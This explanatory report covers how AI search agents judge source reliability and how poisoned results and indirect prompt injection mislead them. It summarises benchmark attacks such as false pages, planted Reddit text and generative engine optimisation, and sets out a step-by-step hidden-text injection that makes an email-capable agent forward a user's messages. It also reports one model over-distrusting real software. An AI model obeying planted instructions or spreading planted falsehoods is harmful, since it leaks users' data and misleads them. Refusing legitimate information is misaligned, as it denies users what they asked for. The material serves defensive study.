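| Search errors | No list in the guide | Six error codes, and an empty list when nothing matches | No list in the guide |

None of the three guides describes a setting for date range or language, or a field for a result's rank or publisher. In Google's example, a source's title is its domain name, such as "uefa.com", which hints at the publisher. Another Google format gives a redirect address instead of the page's own, so the domain name is the only readable clue to where the text came from.

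Developers may not see what the model reads. OpenAI and Google run the searches themselves, and their guides don't specify the form in which the model receives the results, so a developer can't check whether the model received a publication date. Anthropic supplies the date but encrypts the page text.

Anthropic's tool comes closest to reporting failures properly, because it distinguishes an empty list from an error. But even when a search fails, it returns code 200, the web's standard code for success, and puts the error inside the response, so a scaffold that checks only the code would miss the error. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) describes the same problem in other tools, including one that returned code 200 after failing to find a place on a map.

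Anthropic tested the code-based filtering in newer versions of its tool on two research benchmarks. According to Gend's *Dynamic Filtering in Claude Web Search*, performance improved by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. On one of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 69.8% to 77.3%. Like snippets, filtering can leave out information the agent needs. For example, code that keeps only the lines containing "bowline" would delete a warning that begins "Always add a stopper knot".

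## How can an agent judge whether a source is reliable?

Even when a search response has every field filled in, the agent still has to decide which results to believe. Four properties matter, and a result can have some of them without the others. Take the claim that a bowline is safe for tying into a climbing harness:

| Property | What it means here | What the agent can go by |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The page is about bowlines and climbing | Title, text and rank within the service |
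| Popularity | Many people watch the video or link to the page | View counts and sometimes rank |
| Reliability of the publisher | The publisher knows about climbing accidents and corrects its mistakes | Publisher, author and what others write about them |
| Support for the claim | The text or footage backs this claim, including its conditions | Only the passage or footage itself |

A high rank is mainly evidence of relevance and popularity, and in a merged list it may reflect only a tie-break.

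A source's reliability depends on the claim as well as the publisher. The BMC is a good source on climbing, but it accepts the bowline only with a stopper knot, so an agent that cites its page for "the bowline is safe" misleads the climber. Wikipedia's verifiability policy likewise directs editors to a noticeboard to discuss "the reliability of a specific source for a particular statement".

### The web: publishers, authors and addresses

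On a web page, an agent can look for a responsible organisation, a named author, a date and references. The publisher supplies all of these, so they are only a start. The agent usually learns more from a second search for what others have written about the publisher than from the site's own "About" page.

The address is harder to fake, but only the registered name in it identifies the site. In a BMC address, that name is thebmc.co.uk. A site's owner can put almost any words before or after the registered name, including "official" or the name of a well-known company.

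Language models often fail to recognise malicious web addresses. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with addresses of known malicious websites, disguised with reassuring words or familiar names. Each address came in a message about an everyday task, such as tracking a parcel. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses, although their instructions warned them about possible attacks. All 12 are older models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers also reworked disguises that had fooled a model less than 10% of the time, so the figures apply to carefully made disguises rather than to the average malicious link.

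After Kong and colleagues trained a small model on 280 labelled examples, half of them harmless addresses, the rate at which it accepted disguised addresses fell by an average of 81 percentage points. A hybrid tool can also use ordinary software to extract the registered name and put it in a separate field. This makes a disguise easier to spot, but it doesn't show that the site is trustworthy, because attackers can take over normal websites, as they had with some of the malicious sites in the benchmark.

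### Wikipedia: references and revision history

In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, the journal Nature asked experts in 2005 to review 42 of its science articles and their counterparts in Encyclopædia Britannica. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica called the study "fatally flawed", partly because reviewers had seen only excerpts of some of its articles, and Nature rejected the criticism. Either way, the study covered only science articles from 2005, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 2026 article on a knot.

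*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that checked 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia against the rest of the encyclopedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 conflicted with other Wikipedia text, a rate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0%). The true rate of contradictions may be higher, because the system can miss some. This is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one when two articles disagree, and a mistake that no other article contradicts isn't counted.

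Contradictions matter to an agent that reads only one article. The same study examined FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems against Wikipedia. For 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, the verdict depended on which article the checker used as evidence.

*Wikipedia is not a reliable source*, an explanatory essay on Wikipedia, tells editors not to use one Wikipedia article as a source for another, because anyone can change an article at any time and some errors go unnoticed for years. It lists biographies of living people, subjects in the news and contentious topics as especially vulnerable. It also tells editors not to cite websites that copy Wikipedia or books that draw mainly on it.

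Wikipedia's essay on academic use recommends that readers treat an article as a starting point, then look up the source it gives and cite that instead. The essay is advice, not formal policy, but an agent can follow it easily. The agent can open the reference attached to a sentence and check that the reference supports the text, as Wikipedia's page on researching with Wikipedia advises. If the sentence has no reference, the agent has a lead to follow up, not yet a source. For the bowline's history, the lead is a book, *A Sea Grammar*, which the agent can search for.

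Wikipedia's other advantage over most websites is its revision history. About 7% of edits are vandalism, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Don't cite Wikipedia. Write Wikipedia*, though editors often catch it. A reader's chance of seeing vandalism depends on how long each bad edit survives, so it isn't 7%. An agent can lower the risk by checking the history to see whether the sentence it wants to use is only a few hours old. If it cites the article, it can use a permanent link, as Wikipedia's page on citing Wikipedia describes.

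Some articles also carry a quality label, "Good" or "Featured", which means they have passed a review by editors. The standard for "Featured" is higher. The label applies to the whole article, so it is weak evidence for a sentence added after the review.

### Video: channels and original footage

A video result names a channel, but uploaders choose their own channel names. To confirm that a channel belongs to an organisation, an agent can check whether the organisation's website links to it. The number of views shows only how popular the video is.

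Models can also fail to connect an online account with its owner. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose between news sources under different names. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this weakness with deceptive names. A tool should therefore return the channel's full name and handle, and the organisation's website if available.

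Unlike text, video footage can itself be the evidence. A continuous shot of an unloaded bowline shaking loose, if genuine, shows that this can happen, whoever filmed it, but not how often it happens to climbers. If a narrator says over the same footage that the knot dates to 1627, the footage doesn't support that claim, which is only as reliable as the narrator's source.

To judge footage, the agent needs to know who filmed it and when. The upload date isn't enough, since people repost old clips, cut out the context or generate scenes with AI. An agent that has only the transcript relies entirely on the speaker.

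### Which cues do models follow?

Early experiments suggested that signs of reliability had little effect on models' answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected 238 contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web passages arguing for yes or no. They gave five models one passage from each side and recorded which side each model's answer supported. When they edited the passages, adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference or made a passage less convincing. Adding an opening sentence stating that the passage was about the question made it substantially more convincing.

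Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old. Their input also included no web addresses or publication dates, so they couldn't have given much weight to the publisher. Experiments from 2026 add the source's name, which has a large effect.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The sources were fictional too, so the models could not know which fact was true or recognise a publisher. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attached a source to it. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

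This sensitivity to sources is sometimes reasonable. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, models recommending seminar readings chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, and 19% when it was computer vision. But the models handled other credentials inconsistently. Some favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured sources with fewer. Models also responded differently to a news outlet's age than to its founding year, though both give the same information.

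A familiar name can also outweigh the content. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The agents searched the web and picked from the results. The researchers first worked out which websites each model favoured or avoided among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and the agent picked only one of the two:

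| Where the two items came from | How often the agent picked the worse item (median) |
|---|---|
| Worse item from a favoured site, better item from an avoided site | 68% |
| Both from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse item from an avoided site, better item from a favoured site | 2% |

Items from favoured sites might be better in ways that the listed requirements don't capture. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the sites' names and addresses without changing the items' text. Every model picked an item more often when it carried the favoured site's label, by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna. In another test, most of the label's effect came from the address alone. The models were choosing things to buy, book or read, so the effect may be larger or smaller when an agent weighs two factual claims.

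Missing details strengthened the models' preference for certain shops. If a request specified a price and the result didn't show one, some models reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, all five models tested picked the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. A hybrid search tool that leaves out a page's date may similarly lead an agent to assume that a well-known publisher's page is current.

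Telling a model to ignore the source doesn't work well. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose among news articles about 3,855 events, an instruction not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Song and colleagues found that telling models a shop's address had no relation to its prices changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap changed their choices by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption about the shop with another.

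A developer who wants to know how an agent treats sources has to test it on real choices, because its stated preferences may not match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model clearly favoured one kind of source when asked and the opposite kind when it had to choose between facts.

Current frontier models can often tell which way evidence points but are worse at judging how much it should change their estimates. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Yet the probabilities scored no better than answering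 50% every time. They were too low on average, and the models changed them too much after each new result. The order of the experimental results also affected the probabilities, which is a concern when the order of search results may depend on a tie-break.

Igoe and colleagues improved a 30-billion-parameter open model by training it to give accurate probabilities, and it then did better than both frontier models. When they trained a version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Web search differs even more from the training tasks, so the study gives a reason to distrust an agent's stated confidence but doesn't measure how wrong that confidence will be.

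### Three reports or one?

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they reached the claim independently. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a factor for each report, namely how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × factor₁ × factor₂ × factor₃

Suppose an agent gives a claim even odds, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would follow from it whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports expects to be wrong about one such claim in 65, but is wrong about one in five.

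Often the agent can't tell whether a page is a copy. Suppose that an independent author would make the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which gives the factor of four. Now suppose that the second page has a 50% chance of being a copy. The probability that it repeats the claim is

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the claim is false

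so its factor is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the same goes for the third page, the total is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or 90%. Even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the value of agreement.

A hybrid search tool makes it easy to mistake copies of one report for independent confirmation, because its results come from three services that look independent. Say an agent wants to know when the name "bowline" first appeared. The Wikipedia article gives 1627, and so do a hobbyist's web page and the narrator of a video. If the hobbyist and the narrator both took the date from Wikipedia, the agent has only one report. Removing duplicates won't reveal this, because the hobbyist has reworded the article and the narrator is speaking.

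A later source may have copied an earlier one if it repeats an unusual phrase, a minor detail or a mistake and gives no reference of its own. If the hobbyist consulted *A Sea Grammar* and gives the page number, the web page is much better evidence. Independence also depends on the claim, since the same video can copy the date of the knot from another source and still be original evidence of how an unloaded bowline behaves.

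Sometimes a publication copies a claim from Wikipedia and is later cited there as a source for it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents includes a "Sir Malcolm Augustus Thornhill", whom an editor credited in 2007 with making the first cardboard box. Another editor removed the claim a year later, but it kept reappearing. By 2009 it had appeared in at least two books, and it is on hundreds of web pages. An agent that searched for the inventor of the cardboard box could have found books, websites and an encyclopedia that agreed only because of one edit.

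Dates can reveal when Wikipedia cites a source that copied from it. Slashdot's 2008 discussion *Sacha Baron Cohen Wikipedia Entry Creates Circular References* concerned a claim that the comedian had worked at Goldman Sachs. The claim was in Wikipedia before The Independent published its article. The newspaper had apparently copied it from Wikipedia, which then cited the newspaper. An agent can use the revision history to check whether a sentence is older than its reference. If it is, the reference's writer may have copied Wikipedia, and the agent needs a source that predates the sentence.

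Models are poorly equipped to notice copies, because repetition itself sways them. Schuster and colleagues set a fact from a government agency against a conflicting fact from social media, then changed how the social media fact appeared:

| How the social media fact appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
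| Once, with two users named as its source | 6.2 points |

The models favoured the claim over the government's version when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user, but not when it appeared once with two names attached. Repeated text affected their choices much more than the number of sources did. Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore their original preference for the government's version. Extra training combined with a similar instruction worked better on one small model, cutting the effect of repetition by nearly 80%.

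A search tool can therefore help by showing copied text once and listing every address where it appeared. But this may also have a drawback, because the models in the experiment gave little weight to two users when their text appeared only once, and two users who really had checked a fact separately would deserve more weight than one. If the tool or the agent has established that two reports are independent, the context should include a note that they are.

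### Fixed reliability ratings

Tracing every claim to its origin is slow, so a developer might prefer to give each publisher a fixed rating and show it beside the result. The main advantage is that looking up a name in a table takes almost no time and needs no model, while opening pages to check a claim can use thousands of tokens. The rating also stays the same however the page is worded. People can inspect and correct the table, which they can't easily do with preferences hidden inside a model. If the table uses registered domain names, a disguised address won't inherit the rating of the site it imitates.

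Wikipedia's editors keep a list of perennial sources, whose reliability they often discuss. The list summarises their past conclusions and links to the discussions. The editors caution there that "context matters tremendously" and that a consensus can change. An agent that receives only the word "reliable" can't follow the links to read the editors' reasons, as a person can.

The biggest weakness of publisher ratings is that they describe average reliability, while the agent needs to judge one claim. A highly rated medical journal may be a poor guide to computer vision, and a good climbing organisation may have an outdated page. A rating of YouTube as a whole would be almost useless, since it would cover both a mountain rescue team and an anonymous prankster. The ratings would have to apply to individual channels, and there are far too many to rate by hand.

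A model trained on examples in which one source is usually better can also learn to favor that source instead of examining the particular case. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, and the models then chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. Models trained on examples in which each shop had the better product half the time showed no such preference. An agent could use a rating in its context as a similar shortcut, although seeing a rating is not the same as training.

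Ratings also reflect the rater's bias. English Wikipedia's active editors are mostly white and male, and a list based on their consensus may favour the sources they read and trust. Ratings written by a model have the same problem. Most of the larger models that Khan and colleagues tested favoured left-leaning and centrist news outlets. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is perfect in every context. They think it is generally good to trust institutions, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people it has marginalised may be more credible on some matters.

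Relying on ratings hurts new and specialist publishers most, because nobody has rated them. A small club that tests climbing knots may have better evidence on the bowline than any national newspaper, but if the tool treats "unrated" as "unreliable", the agent may never open the club's page. The tool should label the two separately and show each rating's date, subject and a link to the reasons for it.

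With those details, a rating helps the agent decide which results to open first, and may be enough for a fact that would do little harm if wrong. For instructions on tying the knot that holds a climber, the agent should read the passage and find out where its author got the information, whatever the publisher's rating.

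## How often do false search results mislead agents?

Even careful agents sometimes retrieve false pages. In tests that added false pages to the search results, those pages corrupted anywhere from none to nearly all of the answers, depending on the model, the scaffold and the subject.

Unreliable results have several causes. A climbing instructor may write in good faith that a bowline needs no backup knot. A content farm, a site that publishes cheap articles to attract search traffic, may post the same advice without checking it. A shop may praise its own rope in what looks like an independent review. Even if every fact in the review is correct, it misleads an agent that treats it as a fair comparison. Someone may also post false advice specifically so that AI systems will repeat it.

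Deliberate manipulation is harder to notice than an honest mistake. Other pages often contradict a mistake, but one person can write several manipulative pages that seem to agree.

### How common are unreliable results?

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 invented people and collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 judged 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) to be probable content farms, mainly because of shallow text, missing sources or heavy advertising. If such pages were spread at random, about 20% of searches with five results would include at least one (1 − 0.957⁵). The real share is probably lower, because content farms tend to target the same popular queries. Some of these pages may also be correct, even if their text is shallow.

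Second, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Search changed 46 answers. In most of these, the model became more accepting of a risky treatment, often after reading an anecdotal blog. The researchers had chosen obscure questions without settled answers, which are more likely to turn up poor sources, so 4.6% is not a typical rate for health questions.

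Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### SafeSearch: one bad page among real results

For their main test, Dong and colleagues wrote 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful instructions, misinformation and prompt injection (commands planted in a page). Each case pairs a harmless question with a bad outcome, such as recommending an antivirus program without mentioning its poor test results. The researchers kept a case only if Qwen3-8B produced the bad outcome when given the false page but not without it. About 12% of 2,590 drafts passed.

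In the test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false page, and the search tool added it after five real Google results. If the agent searched again, it got only real results. GPT-4.1-mini also graded the answers, and it agreed with each of two human graders on at least 96% of a sample of 200. Without the false page, 0.81% of answers had the bad outcome, so the page caused nearly all the failures.

The researchers tested 17 models with up to three scaffolds. In the fixed search workflow, a program searches once for the user's exact question and passes the results to the model. With tool calling, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The deep research scaffold splits the question into several queries, reviews the findings and can search again, for up to three rounds. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials with the bad outcome:

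| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| Average of these five | 68.6% | 56.8% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |
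| Average of all 17 | 63.1% | 49.3% | Not tested |

Only five models ran with deep research, so its 38.9% average is best compared with the same five models' other averages. Four of them did much better with deep research, probably because further searches let them check the false page against other sources. The fifth, GPT-5-mini, did worse with deep research than with tool calling.

Misinformation was the most effective kind of false page. With tool calling, its attack success rate averaged 61.4%, compared with 45 to 48% for the other four kinds. Against GPT-5, the rate was 0% for prompt injection, 8.3% for misinformation and 13.3% for harmful instructions.

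The ASR rose when the model received fewer search results, because the false page then made up more of what it read. This is a drawback of keeping search output short, although an agent that opens more pages afterwards may avoid it. Users would also struggle to notice the failures. When a model rated how helpful the answers seemed under tool calling, the average score was 92.2 out of 100 with the false page and 91.4 without it.

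### Reminders and filters

Dong and colleagues tried two defences on agents with the fixed workflow. Reminding the agents that websites may be unreliable did little, but having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results first roughly halved the attack success rate. The filter caught 44.2% of the false pages, mostly because little had been done to make them look trustworthy, so it would probably catch fewer well-disguised ones.

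The same model had the highest ASR in the study when it acted as the agent. It could recognise many false pages when that was its only task, but it usually followed them when answering a question. A separate check therefore seems more useful than another sentence in the agent's instructions.

The researchers examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning from 842 trials with the fixed workflow. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time when the summary included a discussion of how credible the sources were, compared with 35% when it did not. But they succeeded slightly more often when the summary included a warning about the false page (19%) than when it did not (14%). These are only correlations, and the summaries omit much of the reasoning.

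### What the simulation leaves out

SafeSearch measures what happens after a false page reaches the agent. An attack success rate (ASR) of 50% does not mean that half of all searches go wrong, because most searches may return no such page. The test does not check whether a false page could get past Google's ranking and spam controls. It covers no other search engine and excludes commercial research agents, whose developers may have added their own protections.

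The rates also depend on how the cases were chosen. The set includes only cases that had already fooled Qwen3-8B. In a smaller test with advertising cases, GPT-5-mini had an ASR of 6.2% on cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, and 30.9% on cases that had also fooled GPT-5-mini itself at its lowest reasoning setting. On the other hand, the main test used one page per case, and the researchers did not ask for persuasive writing. When they did, the ASR rose.

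All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents do.

### Newer models and false recommendations

Some 2026 models resist false recommendations almost completely. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of about ten search results with false ones that promoted a particular brand, and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended it. The ASR was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. The kind of attack mattered as much as the model:

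| What the false results contained | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an ordinary page | 0.3% |
| A false claim in the snippet but not in the page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false evidence in an ordinary page | 2.4% |
| One page that imitated an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agreed | 24.8% |
| A fake institution's page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

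Most models ignored hidden commands but gave weight to false evidence, especially when several pages seemed to support it. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one false page, 55% with two that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating one page made almost no difference, whereas repetition alone swayed the models in experiments by Schuster and colleagues. The position of the false pages in the list had no significant effect.

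These tests also assume that the false pages reach the results, and the questions all ask for recommendations, so a low score does not carry over to every task. In a further test, users asked which skill (an add-on) to install for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and three false pages recommended one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But when there were no false pages, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight of ten cases, although both are real. An agent can get a low ASR by distrusting true and false information alike.

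### When only the false page states the answer

One false page did far more damage in *DRNOISE* (2026). Its 100 questions are about made-up business records. One question is which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates, schedules and delivery records. The researchers then added one document that names the wrong supplier outright.

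| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record every time, but it searched an average of 4.5 times when the false document was available, down from 7.1 when it wasn't. When the researchers put all the relevant records in its context along with the false document, it was able to answer 91 of 100 questions correctly.

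In a single run used for further tests, GPT-5.4 got 12 of 100 right with the false document. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the score to 28. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to as much as 67, but the researchers wrote that instruction knowing what the attack looked like. The apparent source of the false claim mattered less. GPT-5.4 got 35 right when the source was an anonymous, hedged forum post, and 12 when it was either a trade publication or an official audit report.

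Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar collapse in older models. They built four small, invented webs with 15,476 articles in total and put one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it had no limit on searching or reading. It averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, barely more than the 6.45 without the false article. The models tested stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, but this was a small sample from one of the invented webs.

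GPT-5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 5.0% in SafeSearch. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Shah and Ozgur required one exact answer, while an agent in SafeSearch could repeat a claim and still pass if it expressed doubt. Shah and Ozgur also used invented subjects, so GPT-5 had nothing in its memory to compare with the false article, and they placed that article first in the search results, while SafeSearch placed it last. Agents are therefore probably most at risk on obscure questions where one page offers a ready-made answer and the truth takes several steps to find. Many questions that people give to research agents are like this.

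### Planting text where agents already look

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the AI counterpart of search engine optimisation, means writing or changing content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but the same methods work for false claims.

An attacker can add false information to existing pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as those on Reddit and Wikipedia. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling subscriptions. Pages of this kind made up 17 to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved, and the same few appeared repeatedly within a topic.

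For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the public page that the agent retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results, leaving the real web unchanged, and added about 13 words to that page's snippet to recommend something that did not exist. One addition promoted a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin.

The agents retrieved the altered page in 57 to 76% of runs, and 22 to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. Among only the runs in which the agent retrieved the page, the share was 38 to 51%, the figure the paper presents more prominently. When the researchers instead added a longer passage to the end of full Reddit threads, 18 to 31% of reports mentioned the name.

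All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, so a current model might be more sceptical. The experiment also assumes that the planted text survives moderation and, in the main test, appears in the search engine's snippet. Its main lesson is that an attacker can predict which pages agents will read without knowing the user's exact question.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed how they moderate posts. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports recommended a compound that did not exist. The moderators' reports don't show how often the real attacks succeed.

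On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to public platforms, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either commercial product, because that would have required publishing false content on the live web.

### Propaganda and malicious websites

Governments can use the same methods. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired article reporting that chatbots were "pushing sanctioned Russian propaganda". How often an audit finds such propaganda depends heavily on the questions it asks. A question about an obscure false story may retrieve little except the pages that spread it, while a general question about the same war will retrieve many established news sites. Auditors also have to decide whether an answer that cites a propaganda site to debunk it counts as a failure. Two sound audits can therefore report very different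 rates for the same chatbot, and neither rate applies to all political questions.

Stored notes about a user can also change which sources an agent cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and kept the search results fixed. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. Even if a hybrid tool returns identical results for two users, the agent might cite worse sources to one of them.

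Other pages harm people who visit them. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied AI search products that pass on links to phishing, malware and scam sites. To make the answers safer, they tried a prompt alone and an agent that could also check links with a detector, and the agent worked better. Of three detectors, a language model that examined the page's HTML had the highest F1 score, which balances missed threats against false alarms.

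### Could an encyclopedia or a video correct a false web page?

None of these experiments tests whether adding encyclopedia and video searches to a web search corrects a false page or reinforces it. In the closest experiment, *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. An encyclopedia article that states the right answer directly might help in the same way. Even with that report, though, the model gave the false answer to 29 of the 81 questions it had answered correctly before the false document was added.

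An encyclopedia article that repeats a web page's error could make an agent more likely to believe it, since Chen and colleagues found that each additional agreeing source made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept a false recommendation. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade.

Video results seem less likely to correct a false page. Their titles and descriptions rarely contain enough detail to refute a claim, but a title such as "Why climbers don't need a stopper knot" can repeat one. YouTube supplied 7 to 31% of the public pages that Zhang and colleagues' agents retrieved, and one agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The agents read only the text around the videos, so an attacker could mislead them with a description or comment without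 filming anything. Some newer models can process the footage itself, which lets them check the description but also exposes them to false footage.

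## How can retrieved text give an agent instructions?

A retrieved page can mislead an agent with false claims, but it can also contain instructions for the agent to follow. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves the instructions somewhere the agent will read them, rather than typing them into the conversation as in direct prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Later work on indirect prompt injection generally cites the Greshake paper as the origin of the idea.

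### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose the agent that answered the bowline question can also read and send the user's email. An attack could go like this:

1. An attacker publishes a page about climbing knots and adds a sentence directing AI assistants to forward the user's latest messages to a certain address. White text on a white background keeps human visitors from noticing it.
2. A search engine's crawler copies the page into the index.
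3. The user asks whether a bowline is safe for climbing. The agent writes an ordinary query, and the page is among the results.
4. The tool returns text from the page, and the scaffold adds it to the context, next to the developer's instructions and the user's question.
5. The model writes its next step. If it treats the planted sentence as a request, it writes a tool call that forwards the messages.
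6. The scaffold carries out the call, because it has the same form as one the user wanted.
7. The model answers the question about the bowline, and the user sees nothing wrong.

Step 5 is the weak point, because a model reads its context as one long series of tokens. The scaffold can mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. Database software, by contrast, can receive a command and a stranger's data through separate channels, so the data never runs as a command. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in applications built on language models.

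An agent can't ignore every instruction it retrieves. Someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps on the program's website. Even a report on injections by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them, which only works if the agent takes directions from a web page.

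### Retrieval, obedience and harm

An injection does damage only if the agent retrieves it, the model obeys it, and the agent's tools allow the harmful action:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved) × P(harm, if obeyed)

Suppose, for illustration, that one search in 1,000 returns an injection, the model follows one in 100 of those, and half of the ones it follows cause harm. The share of searches that cause harm is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000. That is a small risk for one person, but a service that runs a million searches a day would average five harmful ones.

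The last factor depends mostly on what else the agent can do. An agent that only searches and answers can still give a manipulated recommendation, but it can't make a payment. Access to private files adds the risk of a leak, even if the agent has no email tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes research by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on agents that combine web search with a company's internal documents. Such an agent can leak private text through an ordinary web request, for instance by including it in an address it opens.

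None of the studies below measures all three factors. Scans of the web count injections without showing how often a search returns them. Most tests of models start with the injection already in the context, so they measure obedience and sometimes harm, but not retrieval.

### The ways in

| Way in | What the attacker needs | Text that reaches the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
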